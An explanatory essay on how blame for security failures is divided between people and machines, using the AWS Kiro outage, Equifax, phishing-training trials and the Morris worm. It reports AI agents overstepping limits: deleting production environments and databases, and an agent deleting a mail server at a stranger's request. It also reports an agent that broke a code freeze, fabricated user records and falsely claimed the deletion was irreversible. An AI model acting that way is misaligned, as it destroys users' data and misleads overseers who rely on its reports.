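# How computer security failures are attributed to human error or to the agency of machines

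## How a computer security failure is given a cause

Attributing a computer security failure means saying who or what caused it and who should answer for it. (Security staff also use "attribution" for the narrower task of naming an attacker.) A security failure occurs when someone or something enters or alters a system, exposes its contents or makes it unavailable, against its owner's rules. For most of the history of computing, the candidates for blame were the people who used, built, managed or attacked the system. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. Companies have recently begun to let these agents change and delete working systems, so an agent is now also a candidate for blame when one of those systems fails.

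### The AWS interruption of December 2025

A small outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, led to an unusually open dispute over its cause. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that a system customers use to explore their cloud costs had failed for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. They said Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of computing resources on which a service runs.

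Amazon told the newspaper that this was "user error, not AI error". It said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which made it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". In a later rebuttal, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon traced the interruption to a misconfigured role (a named bundle of permissions) and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand.

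The two accounts overlap a good deal. An AWS spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management feature had gone down in December, and Amazon said the fault was in a single region in mainland China. Amazon called an AI tool's involvement a "coincidence", and so accepted that the tool was involved. Both sides say the engineer had wide permissions. The newspaper's sources added that the change did not need a second person's approval, as it normally would, and Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Amazon did not deny the deletion. In the body of its rebuttal, it did not mention Kiro or the 13 hours, and it called the interruption "brief".

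The only real factual dispute was over a second outage, and it does not affect the December case. The newspaper's sources said that an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier disruption. Amazon first replied that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

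The disagreement in the AWS case is over which of the accepted facts to call the cause. Amazon named the permissions. A senior AWS employee who spoke to the Financial Times named the decision to let an agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Other employees pointed to AWS's practice of treating its AI tools as an extension of the operator and giving them the operator's permissions. The Decoder, in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, remarked that AWS introduced its new safeguards only after the failure, which is hard to reconcile with blaming one user's mistake. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classes the same event as a malfunction of an AI system.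 The entry is weak evidence of what happened, because an AI model wrote it, the OECD says it is not an official view, and it calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized" although the newspaper's sources said that engineers had allowed them.

### What the but-for test can settle

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. Investigators can test for one by imagining the factor absent, with everything else unchanged, and asking whether the failure would still have happened. With narrower permissions, Kiro could not have deleted the environment. If the agent had chosen a smaller repair, there would have been nothing to recreate. If the engineer had checked each step, or a colleague had needed to approve the change, somebody would probably have stopped it. All four factors pass the test, though the last two are less certain. The test is good at ruling out irrelevant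 factors, but it cannot rank those that remain. Choosing one as "the cause" requires a further criterion, such as which factor was abnormal, which one somebody had a duty to prevent, or which is easiest to fix.

In its remark about "any developer tool or manual action", Amazon makes a different comparison. It replaces the agent with a person who has the same permissions, rather than removing the agent's action. That person certainly could have deleted the environment. It is harder to know whether a competent engineer, given the same fault to repair, would have done so, and how much the agent mattered depends on the answer. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its rebuttal contains no figures. It also omits the engineer's instruction to Kiro and the record of the agent's steps, which an outsider would need in order to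 judge.

After a series of outages on its retail website in March 2026, Amazon published another correction of the Financial Times. It said that only one incident had involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error. The label fits this case better than the December one, because a person read the advice and chose to act on it. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro both chose the December deletion and carried it out.

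Companies also have reasons to prefer one label. Amazon sells Kiro to customers. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, the cloud-cost consultant Corey Quinn (2026) could not recall AWS ever having demanded a newspaper correction over a routine disruption, and he read the two posts as defending AI's reputation at the expense of the engineers'. Quinn writes as a satirist and relies on memory, so his account is suggestive at most. The technology writer Om Malik argued more generally in April 2026 that the public forgives failures blamed on people but reacts far more harshly to those blamed on machines. If so, a finding of "user error" does less damage to a firm that sells the machine. This motive gives readers a reason to want the logs, but it does not make Amazon's finding false.

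### Four kinds of human error

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a person or program do what the owner's rules forbid. One common source is misconfiguration, in which a sound component has the wrong settings. According to Amazon, the permission system worked as intended, but someone had misconfigured the December role by giving it overly broad permissions.

"Human error" is a looser term. It covers mistakes by different people, sometimes made years apart.

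An operator error is a mistake by a person using or running a system. In February 2017, an AWS employee following an established playbook entered one input to a command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. The outage spread to many other services. This was a clear case of operator error, but AWS responded by modifying the tool, as Data Center Knowledge reported in *AWS Outage that Broke the Internet Caused by Mistyped Command*. The command's acceptance of a dangerous input was also a but-for cause of the outage.

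A design error is a mistake in how people built the system. In October 2025 a much larger AWS outage began in the software that maintains the network addresses of a database service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of a program were applying address plans at the same time. One was running late and wrote an old plan over a newer one. The other then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the service with an empty address record. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to step in and fix it by hand. AWS named this latent defect in its automation as the root cause. Amazon has some grounds for explaining the December outage differently, because nobody has shown a defect in Kiro, and an agent can take a destructive route that its permissions allow without any component being broken.

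A specification error is a mistake in stating what a system should do, so that the system can follow the instruction and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the engineer asked Kiro to clear a fault but didn't say that the service had to stay up. Deleting and rebuilding the environment would then have satisfied the request. The instruction given in December is not public, so this is a guess, but it shows how an outcome that looks like bad judgement by a machine can begin with an omission by a person.

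An oversight failure is a failure to watch a system, or to stop it when there was reason to. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, used the coding agent Claude Code to update a website. A small set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were live, and it erased the production system, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and that, by letting it both make and execute the changes, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. His case combines a misconfiguration with an oversight failure, as the AWS case seems to, but here the engineer blamed himself.

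### Autonomy and machine agency

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses its own means or goals without human direction. Amazon's phrase "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" treats access and autonomy as rival explanations, but these tools are designed so that an agent needs both before it can act. Microsoft's *Run modes*, a documentation page for its own agent, explains that the run mode determines whether the agent asks first, permissions determine what it can reach, and an action goes ahead only if both allow it. Kiro's *Privacy and security* page makes the same distinction. Kiro's Supervised and Autopilot modes have identical capabilities and differ only in when the user reviews the work. A finding that the permissions were too broad therefore does not rule out that the agent also had too much autonomy.

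Amazon also said that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action. Kiro's documentation only partly supports this. In May 2026, its *Autopilot* page listed Autopilot as the default mode, in which the agent edits files and runs commands without approval at each step. According to the security page, as of August, Kiro requests approval before running a command unless the user has put that command on a trusted list, but most file edits in Autopilot take effect immediately. Both pages date from after the outage, so they cannot show how the engineer had set up the tool.

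An agent can also have considerable autonomy but limited access. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro's servers lets an agent investigate alarms at night. The agent chooses how to investigate, but 96.9% of its tool calls only read data, and an engineer makes the final decision.

Machine agency is a stronger claim than autonomy because it treats a system's own choices as causes in their own right, and not only as a relay for people's choices. The Replit incident of July 2025 tests this claim better than the AWS outage does, because the user had tried to forbid changes. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building a project with the coding agent of the company Replit. As *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) summarises the reports, the agent deleted records on about 1,200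 executives and 1,200 companies during a code freeze, generated some 4,000 fictitious user records, and wrongly stated that the deletion was irreversible. The agent can hardly be described as relaying Lemkin's wishes. Even so, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* treats access as the decisive issue, because the agent could reach production data from a development task and no technical barrier enforced the freeze. The agent's choice and the missing barrier were both but-for causes. Because the agent's statement about recovery was false, investigators have to work from logs and backups rather than the agent's own explanation.

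### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Who should answer for a failure is a separate question from what caused it. Responsibility is moral, and depends on whether a person had enough knowledge and control to be blamed fairly. Accountability is the duty to explain a failure and accept its consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished. The three can fall on different parties. An engineer may be responsible for a careless setting while the employer has to account for it in public. A court may also order an employer to pay when no individual did anything blameworthy.

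An organisation cannot easily shift legal responsibility to its software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) records that a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

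### The attacker

These cases are all accidents, and safety engineers have long divided the blame for accidents among operators, designers and managers. Security normally adds an attacker who wants the failure to happen. The attacker's act is deliberate and usually comes last in the chain of causes, so it seems to excuse everyone earlier in the chain, such as the employee who was deceived or the company that was attacked. The but-for test does not excuse them, because the intrusion required the weakness as well as the intruder. People can also give the attacker too little weight. Malik lists the ransomware attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline as a case of human error because it was traced to a former employee's old account, and hardly mentions the criminals.

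An AI agent makes it harder to assign a cause to a security failure because it can be either the attacker or the one deceived. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents working among several people, an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The requester resembles an attacker and the agent resembles a deceived employee, but nobody can discipline or retrain the agent as they would an employee. *Agents of Chaos* leaves open whether the owner, the requester or the organisation that deployed the agent should be held responsible.

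Tampering can also be mistaken for a fault in the machine. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which poisoned shared memory (corrupted notes that agents rely on) looked like misalignment (an AI model's pursuit of something its makers did not intend). If the record shows only the agent's final action, an investigator may blame the model for what an outsider did.

The intruder may also be an agent. When an agent from an OpenAI test broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face could see what the agent was doing but, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains, had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was behind it. The link emerged only when the two companies' investigations met. Human attackers hide their identity too, but once identified they can stand trial. Because an agent cannot, if nobody told it to attack, investigators look for someone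 to hold responsible among the people who built it, ran it, or failed to secure the systems involved.

Some people blame computer security failures on users and operators, while others blame designers and those who specify the task, the organisation that set the working conditions, or the machine itself. A fifth view is that whoever controls the evidence decides where the blame goes. Supporters of these views disagree about whether the machine changed the outcome, whether its overseers could have stopped it, how people divide blame between humans and machines, and who is legally responsible.

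## The view that users and operators are at fault

When Amazon called the Kiro outage "user error", it gave an explanation that security staff have offered for decades, that the machine was sound and a person was at fault. The usual phrase is that people are the "weakest link". The psychologist Mc Mahon (2020), in *In Defence of the Human Factor*, wants the phrase retired and traces its popularity to Bruce Schneier's *Secrets and Lies* (2000) and to *The Art of Deception* (2002) by Kevin Mitnick and William Simon. Schneier asked readers to imagine a flawless computer with strong cryptography. Somebody eventually has to use it, and he thought this interaction was the biggest risk of all.

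Part of the argument is that attackers look for the easiest way in, and fooling people takes less effort than exploiting code. A flaw in code has to be discovered, and the maker can then close it with a patch (a corrective update). People can't be fixed this way, so a trick that fools them keeps working. An attacker can also try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of repeated attempts over eight months of simulated phishing (deceptive messages that lead people to open a malicious link or give away a password) at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. In the first month, 9.7% of the 19,789 employees clicked. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided all seven earlier messages. A false notice about vacation policy fooled 30.8%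 of the people who received it.

Attackers also target people who can do things the attacker cannot. In pretexting, the attacker invents a story to talk the victim into helping, often by phone, where a company's email filters offer no protection. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) links the method to several prominent ransomware attacks and notes how hard it is to train help-desk staff not to be helpful.

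### How many breaches include a human act

Supporters of this view most often cite Verizon, an American telecoms company that compiles breach data each year from almost a hundred contributors. In its 2022 report, 82% of breaches involved a "human element". According to Tech Newsday's *Human error tops causes of data breaches, says Verizon report* (2022), this figure covered stolen credentials (passwords and other proofs of identity), phishing, misuse and error. Error alone accounted for 14% of breaches, so the article's headline overstated what Verizon had measured.

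The share has since fallen to 62%, but much of the change comes from how Verizon counts. The 2023 edition gave 74%. In 2024 Verizon stopped counting malicious insiders, because it wanted to measure what awareness training might affect, and reported 68%. It described this as roughly the same as the year before, which implies that the new definition accounts for most of the six-point drop. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, presented the 68% in *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024) as a sign that people remain the greatest risk to an organisation.

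Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) quotes Verizon as saying that the human element, at around 60%, had "remained roughly the same as last year". The previous edition had reported 68%, so this is true only if Verizon had recalculated the earlier figure. In 2026 the figure rose to 62%, but Verizon advised against reading much into the two-point difference, which was within its margins of error. The mix of cases has also changed, because contributors come and go and because Verizon collected far more data in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns for the 2026 edition. The five annual figures of 82, 74, 68, 60 and 62% therefore do not measure the same quantity. The figure also varies by industry, from 54% in healthcare to 68% in education, according to Verizon's summary of the 2026 edition.

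The kinds of breach the figure counts matter more for blame than its size. The security company DomainTools reproduced the breakdown of the 2025 figure: credential abuse in 32% of breaches, social actions such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14% and interaction with malware in 7%. These add up to 76%, more than the overall figure, because a single breach can fall under several headings. Someone whose password was stolen may have chosen a bad one, or may have done nothing wrong and lost it in a breach at another company. Someone deceived by a skilled criminal has made a mistake of a sort, but the criminal worked to cause it. Only the errors are plainly the fault of the person who made them, and even there the count doesn't show who gave that person the task, the tools and the deadline.

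The 2026 edition also contains the best statistical evidence against the view. Software flaws are now attackers' most common way in, accounting for 31% of the breaches for which Verizon tracks an entry route, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse, the previous leader, fell from 22% to 13%, though it would have stood at 16% if Verizon had not just added pretexting to its list of entry routes. Phishing held steady at 16% and pretexting reached 6%, so the three routes that depend on a person or a password still add up to about 35%, slightly more than software flaws. Verizon therefore overstates the change when it says on its website that hackers are shifting "from tricking people to exploiting systems".

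A defender of the view can also count many of the software flaws as human failures, because somebody neglected to install the patch. The 2026 data partly support this. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38%, and the median repair took 43 days. Of the flaws under near-constant attack, 80% had been public since before 2024. But the workload has grown. One of Verizon's research partners recorded 68.7 million instances of such flaws in 2022 and 527.3 million in 2025, across a similar number of organisations. Each year, 60% to 70% of them were still open after a week, however mature the organisation. Since even the best-run organisations in the data cannot keep up, a missed patch is weak evidence that one administrator was careless.

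### Where the 95% figure comes from

Some sources give a much higher figure than Verizon's. In *Why cybersecurity’s future depends on people, not just technology*, written for the World Economic Forum, Contreras Diaz, Camacho and colleagues (2025) state that 95% of data breaches in 2024 "were tied to human error". They name no source. The figure may come from a recent survey, but the same percentage had already appeared years earlier. The Forum's 2022 risk report attributed 95% of cybersecurity issues to human error, according to Insurance Journal (2022), and the number goes back at least to a 2014 IBM report.

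IBM's claim was narrower than the versions that followed. Awareity's *IBM Security Services 2014 Cyber Security Intelligence Index* (2015) quotes it as saying that human error was "a contributing factor" in over 95% of the incidents investigated. SC Media's *“Human error” contributes to nearly all cyber incidents, study finds* adds that the data came from close to 1,000 of IBM's own security clients, in 133 countries, and that the incidents dated from 2013. The incidents were of many kinds, and Security Intelligence, IBM's own website, noted that only 3% were serious enough to be "noteworthy". The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence about breaches in general and no evidence about breaches in 2024.

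IBM's list of errors was also very broad, and only 5% of incidents involved none of them. The most common error was opening an infected attachment or an unsafe link, but the list included misconfigured systems, poor patching, default passwords, lost laptops and emails sent to the wrong address. Administrators configure and patch servers, and ordinary employees have no say in it. Verizon's four headings for 2025 do not mention missed patches, which is one reason the two companies' figures can't be compared.

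"Contributing factor" became "cause" almost immediately. VentureBeat's *95% of successful security attacks are the result of human error* made the change in its headline and opened with the words "It's all your fault." In but-for terms, IBM had found that a human mistake was usually among the conditions of an incident. It had not shown that the mistake mattered more than the other conditions, or that the reader had made it.

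### The missed patch at Equifax

In a well-known case, the former chief executive of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, publicly blamed the company's 2017 breach partly on an operator's mistake. Intruders had entered through a known flaw in widely used web software and taken the personal data of about 148 million people. Richard Smith, who had just stepped down as chief executive, testified to a House subcommittee in October 2017. He accepted responsibility as head of the company, but said that the person whose job was to pass on the instruction to patch had not done so, and that a scanner had missed the unpatched software.

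Both failures happened, and both pass the but-for test. The US government had warned of the flaw in early March, and Equifax's security team had told staff to patch it within 48 hours. If someone had patched the affected system, the intruders who arrived in May would have needed another way in. Smith's testimony is a good account of how they got in.

Blaming an individual for the Equifax breach leaves out why one omission could do so much damage. *The Equifax Data Breach*, a December 2018 report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, called the breach "entirely preventable". The staff found that Equifax had no clear lines of authority between the people who wrote its security policy and the people who ran its systems. The intruders entered a system that dated from the 1970s. A device meant to inspect its traffic had not done so for 19 months because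 a digital certificate had expired, one of more than 300 that Equifax had let lapse. When employees renewed the certificate in late July 2017, they noticed the suspicious traffic almost at once, but the intruders had already been inside for 76 days.

Equifax dismissed a senior technology manager the day before Smith testified, for failing to forward the email about the patch. According to the committee's staff, the email had gone to more than 400 people and nobody had told him to forward it. They called the dismissal a gratuitous public-relations move. If a company's protection depends on one of 400 recipients passing on a message, replacing that recipient will not solve the problem. The operator's mistake explains how the intruders got in, but it explains much less about how they stayed for 76 days without Equifax noticing.

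Companies still give explanations like Smith's. This Week in Security's *That company's big hack probably wasn't an employee's fault* lists several recent ones. The retailer Marks & Spencer pointed to an employee of its outsourced IT provider, the hospital group Ascension blamed a contractor's "honest mistake", and the AI company Anthropic attributed the accidental release of its source code to human error. The article argues that an employee is rarely if ever at fault, and that the burden lies with the leader at the top. It offers far less evidence for this than the House staff had for Equifax, and it moves the blame from one person to another. But it is right that limiting what each account can reach reduces the damage from any one person's mistake.

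### The "deficient user"

Researchers have objected to the view for almost as long as it has been popular. "Users Are Not the Enemy" (1999), by Anne Adams and Angela Sasse, drew on 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews about how people handle passwords at work. Employees broke the rules by writing passwords down, choosing weak ones and sharing them with colleagues. Adams and Sasse found that they often did so because the rules were unworkable. For example, some had to remember many passwords and change them often, and some worked in teams that shared tasks while the policy required individual passwords. Security departments told users little about actual threats, so users formed their own ideas of what needed protecting. The study was small, and people have a motive to make excuses for their own lapses. Still, it shifted attention from users' carelessness to the burden that security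 rules place on them.

Nina Klimburg-Witjes and Alexander Wentland studied the security experts instead. For "Hacking Humans?" (2021), they observed three cybersecurity conferences and analysed documents on social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access. They found that speakers repeatedly described a "deficient user", an oblivious employee whose flaws need fixing. They argue that this portrayal shifts responsibility from the institution to the individual. Their work provides good evidence of how experts talk about employees, but it cannot show whether the experts are wrong about them. A speaker who exaggerates the stupidity of users may still be right that attackers exploit them.

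*Is the responsibilization of the cyber security risk reasonable and judicious?* (Renaud, Flowerday and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar charge against governments. "Responsibilization" means the state advises people how to avoid a risk, then leaves them to bear the consequences if they fail. Renaud and colleagues contrast this with burglary and fire. Householders are expected to lock their doors, but police pursue the burglar, and a fire brigade comes whether or not the owner was careful. The victim of a computer attack mostly gets advice, much of it conflicting. They ask whether ordinary owners can have the necessary skills, and whether it is wise to rely on them when a few insecure machines can harm many other people. These are strong reasons for public help at home, but they carry less weight in a company, which can choose its employees' equipment and pay specialists to look after it.

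The same paper gives an example of how readily people blame users. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Some early reports blamed a user for falling for a phishing message. After others showed that no user had done so, journalists blamed Microsoft for not issuing a patch, then the health service for not applying the patch that Microsoft had in fact issued, then the British government for underfunding the service, then the intelligence agencies, and finally North Korea.

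Mc Mahon doubts that the other parts of a system are any stronger than its users. Apple issued about 20 security updates for its phone software in 2019, and he asks whether anyone would blame drivers if cars needed a repair every fortnight. He also points out that an office worker may click on hundreds of links a day as part of the job before one turns out to be malicious. Because filters catch most phishing, people get less practice at recognising it. He suspects that investigators blame the user because this is an "acceptable" cause that a firm can deal with cheaply, while fixing the software would be slow and expensive.

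Critics show that blaming users is often unkind and sometimes convenient, but supporters of the view can fairly reply that an unfair accusation can still identify a real cause. Someone did click or leave the patch uninstalled. Better design can't prevent every such error, because people authorized to move money or reset accounts must be able to do so when a request is genuine. Even an essay in Slate that treats users' mistakes as evidence that technology is failing them concedes that engineers do well to keep a healthy cynicism about how easily people are deceived. Some operators are also professionals who accepted a duty and had the means to carry it out.

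Contreras Diaz and colleagues extend this reply to AI. They worry that people will give a system a vague instruction, let it act, and then deny responsibility for the result, and they want workers to learn that "delegation does not erase responsibility". The argument fits the case of Alexey Grigorev, who blamed himself after Claude Code erased his database. It is less convincing when an employer requires staff to use a tool they have no time to check.

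### Whether training helps

If users are the weak link, the natural remedy is to train them, and many organisations do. UC San Diego Health required every employee to take a yearly online course, and those who clicked on a simulated phishing email could also be sent straight to a page of "embedded" training. Ho and colleagues tested both of these common methods, using a design that few earlier studies had matched.

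The researchers could not withhold the yearly course, so they compared employees who had taken it at different times. Earlier research had found that knowledge from such training fades within months, so if the course worked, people who had just finished it should have clicked less than people who had taken it long before. The researchers found no significant relation between clicking and the time since the course. Even employees who were overdue for it did about as well as those who had completed it in the past month.

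They tested the embedded training in a randomised trial, in which the hospital assigned each employee to one of five groups of roughly 3,950 people. Everyone received about one simulated phishing email a month. The order of the emails varied, so that a drop in clicks caused by an easy email late in the trial would not be mistaken for learning. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got advice that was either general or specific to the email, presented as either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

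Training helped a little. The odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the trained groups than in the control group (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), an absolute difference of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Click rates ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for the one about vacation policy, so a more persuasive email can raise the click rate by many times the amount that training lowers it.

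The trial's weak result partly reflects how little training employees received. Only people who clicked saw any training, a median of 10% in each exercise, so many members of the "trained" groups had received none. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who had not finished one. The exercise may have caused this, or careful people may be more likely both to finish exercises and to avoid bad links. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because people who finished a page of plain text showed no such benefit. A defender of training can reasonably say that the hospital tested a poor version of it, though it is the version most employers buy.

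Other field trials also suggest that training helps little. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees, by Lain and colleagues, in which trained staff clicked more often than untrained staff. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than an email that warned of consequences for failing the next test. Most of the encouraging results come from laboratories, where volunteers may spend 15 minutes on material that employees close at once. One exception, listed in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), is a 2017 field experiment by Jensen and colleagues with 355 students and staff at a university. Training people to pause and think worked better than a set of rules or no training, but the test came only ten days later. In a more recent hospital simulation, Yeng (2026) found fewer clicks among staff who had been primed, but the difference was not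 statistically significant and the estimates were imprecise.

Email training may also prepare people for the wrong attack. In the simulations that Verizon reviewed, the median success rate of lures sent by voice or text message was 40% higher than that of lures sent by email, though this figure comes from only 35 campaigns.

These results support the claim that users and operators cause security failures, but weaken the claim that they are at fault. People are easy to fool, even after training. But if more than half of a hospital's staff will click a phishing link within eight months, clicking is normal behaviour, and it is hard to blame one nurse for it. It is fairer to blame an administrator who failed to act despite having a clear instruction, enough time and the necessary authority. The employer knows from its own exercises that somebody will click next month, and it decides how much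 of its network that person's account can reach.

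## The view that designers and specifiers are at fault

Some writers trace security failures to the people who design systems and the people who specify what those systems should do. A click on a malicious link, for example, can do serious harm only if somebody has built a system that lets it. These writers argue that every machine failure is indirectly a human failure, because a machine does only what its construction and inputs determine, and people chose the construction. Even when an attacker supplies the input, on this view, a designer decided how the machine would respond to it.

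### Why a bug is somebody's error

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra put this view bluntly. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, a talk dated December 1988, he proposed that programmers say "error" instead of "bug" because the change "squarely puts the blame where it belongs", on the programmer. He thought "bug" was dishonest because it suggests something that crept in while nobody was looking, which hides the fact that the programmer created the fault. He added that people who call a program with one bug "almost correct" would have to call it wrong if they called the bug an error.

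He also wanted universities to fine anyone who spoke of programs as wanting, knowing or believing things, charging undergraduates a quarter and professors five dollars. His main reason was that he thought picturing a program as a person leads people to trace its behaviour step by step, when they should be proving things about its text. Although blame was not his main concern, the ban fits well with the view that designers and specifiers are at fault, since it is hard to blame a program that wants nothing.

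Dijkstra did not assume that programmers usually know what they have built. Pressing a pencil slightly harder makes the line slightly thicker, but changing a single bit of a program can have drastic effects. Testing can reveal errors but can never show that none are left. He concluded that programmers must prove that each program meets its specification. So when he blames a programmer for an error nobody noticed, he assumes the programmer had a duty to rule it out.

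The philosopher Deborah Johnson reached a related conclusion in *Computer systems* (2006), which sets out five conditions from the philosophy of action. The agent must have mental states, including an intention to act. It must do something outwardly, its mental state must cause what it does, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson accepts that computers plausibly meet the last four conditions, but not the first. She argues that even if their internal states counted as mental, computers would still lack an intention to act that arises from freedom.

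Johnson argues that the designer, the artifact and the user act together and that all three deserve scrutiny, so she does not treat machines as morally neutral. Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody meant to kill that child, and the mine exploded without anyone's help. But its designers made it explode under any sufficient weight, and soldiers chose where to put it. The soldiers' part makes it harder to blame designers alone, because Johnson blames people rather than machines but does not say which people should bear most of the blame.

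### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, lost control of a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that he had written and released onto the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 machines. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeal ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how inadequate network security was. He designed the worm to use little computing time so that it would spread widely without drawing attention.

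Several copies of the worm on one machine would slow the machine and reveal the worm. Morris therefore had the worm check for an existing copy before installing a new one. He worried that other programmers would stop the worm by making their machines falsely report that they already had a copy, so he had it install itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He also designed each copy to stop running when its machine shut down, which typically happened every week or two. The plan depended on how often the worm would return to an infected machine, which Morris badly underestimated.

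A rough calculation shows how much the estimate mattered. If an infected machine receives *n* further visits, it gains about *n*/7 extra copies. Seven visits between shutdowns would add one copy, which might pass unnoticed. But *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) records a machine at the University of Chicago that logged more than 225 attempted infections in seven and a half hours. An infected machine with that many visits would gain about 32 copies. Princeton's main computer crashed, and the load on a machine at the University of Utah reached 100, compared with a normal load below 10 for such machines.

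Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, describes the rule slightly differently from the court. In his account, one worm in seven never checked for other copies, and he thought this was probably the main cause of the overload. He also found that the check could fail on a heavily loaded machine, which left surplus copies running and could make the overload worse.

The press reported that the worm had infected 6,000 computers, but the true number is uncertain. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the figure to an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were infected, a rate someone had then applied to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely. The worm destroyed no files, and the main harm was lost computing and staff time.

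Morris's intentions are also hard to establish. The New York Times' *Author of Computer 'Virus' Is Son Of N.S.A. Expert on Data Security*, published three days after the release, relied on three unnamed sources who called the program an experiment. The newspaper reported that it was supposed to spread slowly and unseen, but "a design error" made it copy itself out of control. Morris declined on legal advice to speak to Cornell's inquiry. Spafford, writing before the trial, warned against guessing motives from code. He noted that the worm contained no commands to damage data, but also no way to stop its spread. Cornell's inquiry found no evidence that Morris had intended uncontrolled copying, and the appeal court likewise accepted that he had not anticipated it.

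### Author, vendors and administrators

Cornell's commission blamed Morris. It called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and found that he had shown "reckless disregard" for them, according to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989). Recklessness is a good description because it does not require Morris to have foreseen what actually happened. He knew that extra copies could crash a machine, since he had built in a check to prevent them. He then weakened that check based on a guess and released a program he had no way to call back.

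A fuller copy of the same article, which Comer (1989) posted as *a nice summary of the Cornell report*, adds that Morris made only minimal efforts to stop the worm and told nobody in a position of responsibility. The court's account is slightly more favorable to Morris. When he saw how fast the worm was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message got through too late.

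The worm also entered other people's machines through openings that Morris had not designed. Two were flaws in standard programs. One arose from library routines that accept input without checking whether it fits in the memory set aside for it. Spafford wrote that experienced programmers knew these routines were hazardous and that many went on using them. The other involved a mail program's testing option, which many vendors and administrators left switched on. The evidence shows only that the general dangers were familiar, so it would be unfair to say that vendors had knowingly shipped both of these exact holes. Cornell's commission similarly described the many security flaws in Unix, the operating system concerned, as "generally well known".

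The vendors' response to the worm makes a stronger case against them. More than a month later, several had reportedly still not supplied corrections for the two flaws. Officials of one major vendor told the GAO that a single fix could require about a dozen patches for different machines and versions, that each patch had to be screened for new holes, and that sending the fix to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. These are real difficulties, but some vendors held corrections for their next software revision, which could take six to nine months, and left their customers at risk in the meantime.

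Administrators also had failings. Many were researchers who looked after the computers part-time, and the GAO heard that some lacked the expertise to understand what had attacked them. Some sites reported that the worm had quickly guessed more than half of their passwords. Users had chosen those passwords, but Spafford pointed out that the program for setting them did little to reject obvious ones. He rejected the idea that the victims were responsible, comparing it to blaming an arson victim for not living in a fireproof house. Many sites had no access to the source code, the human-readable text of a program, so they could not have repaired the software themselves.

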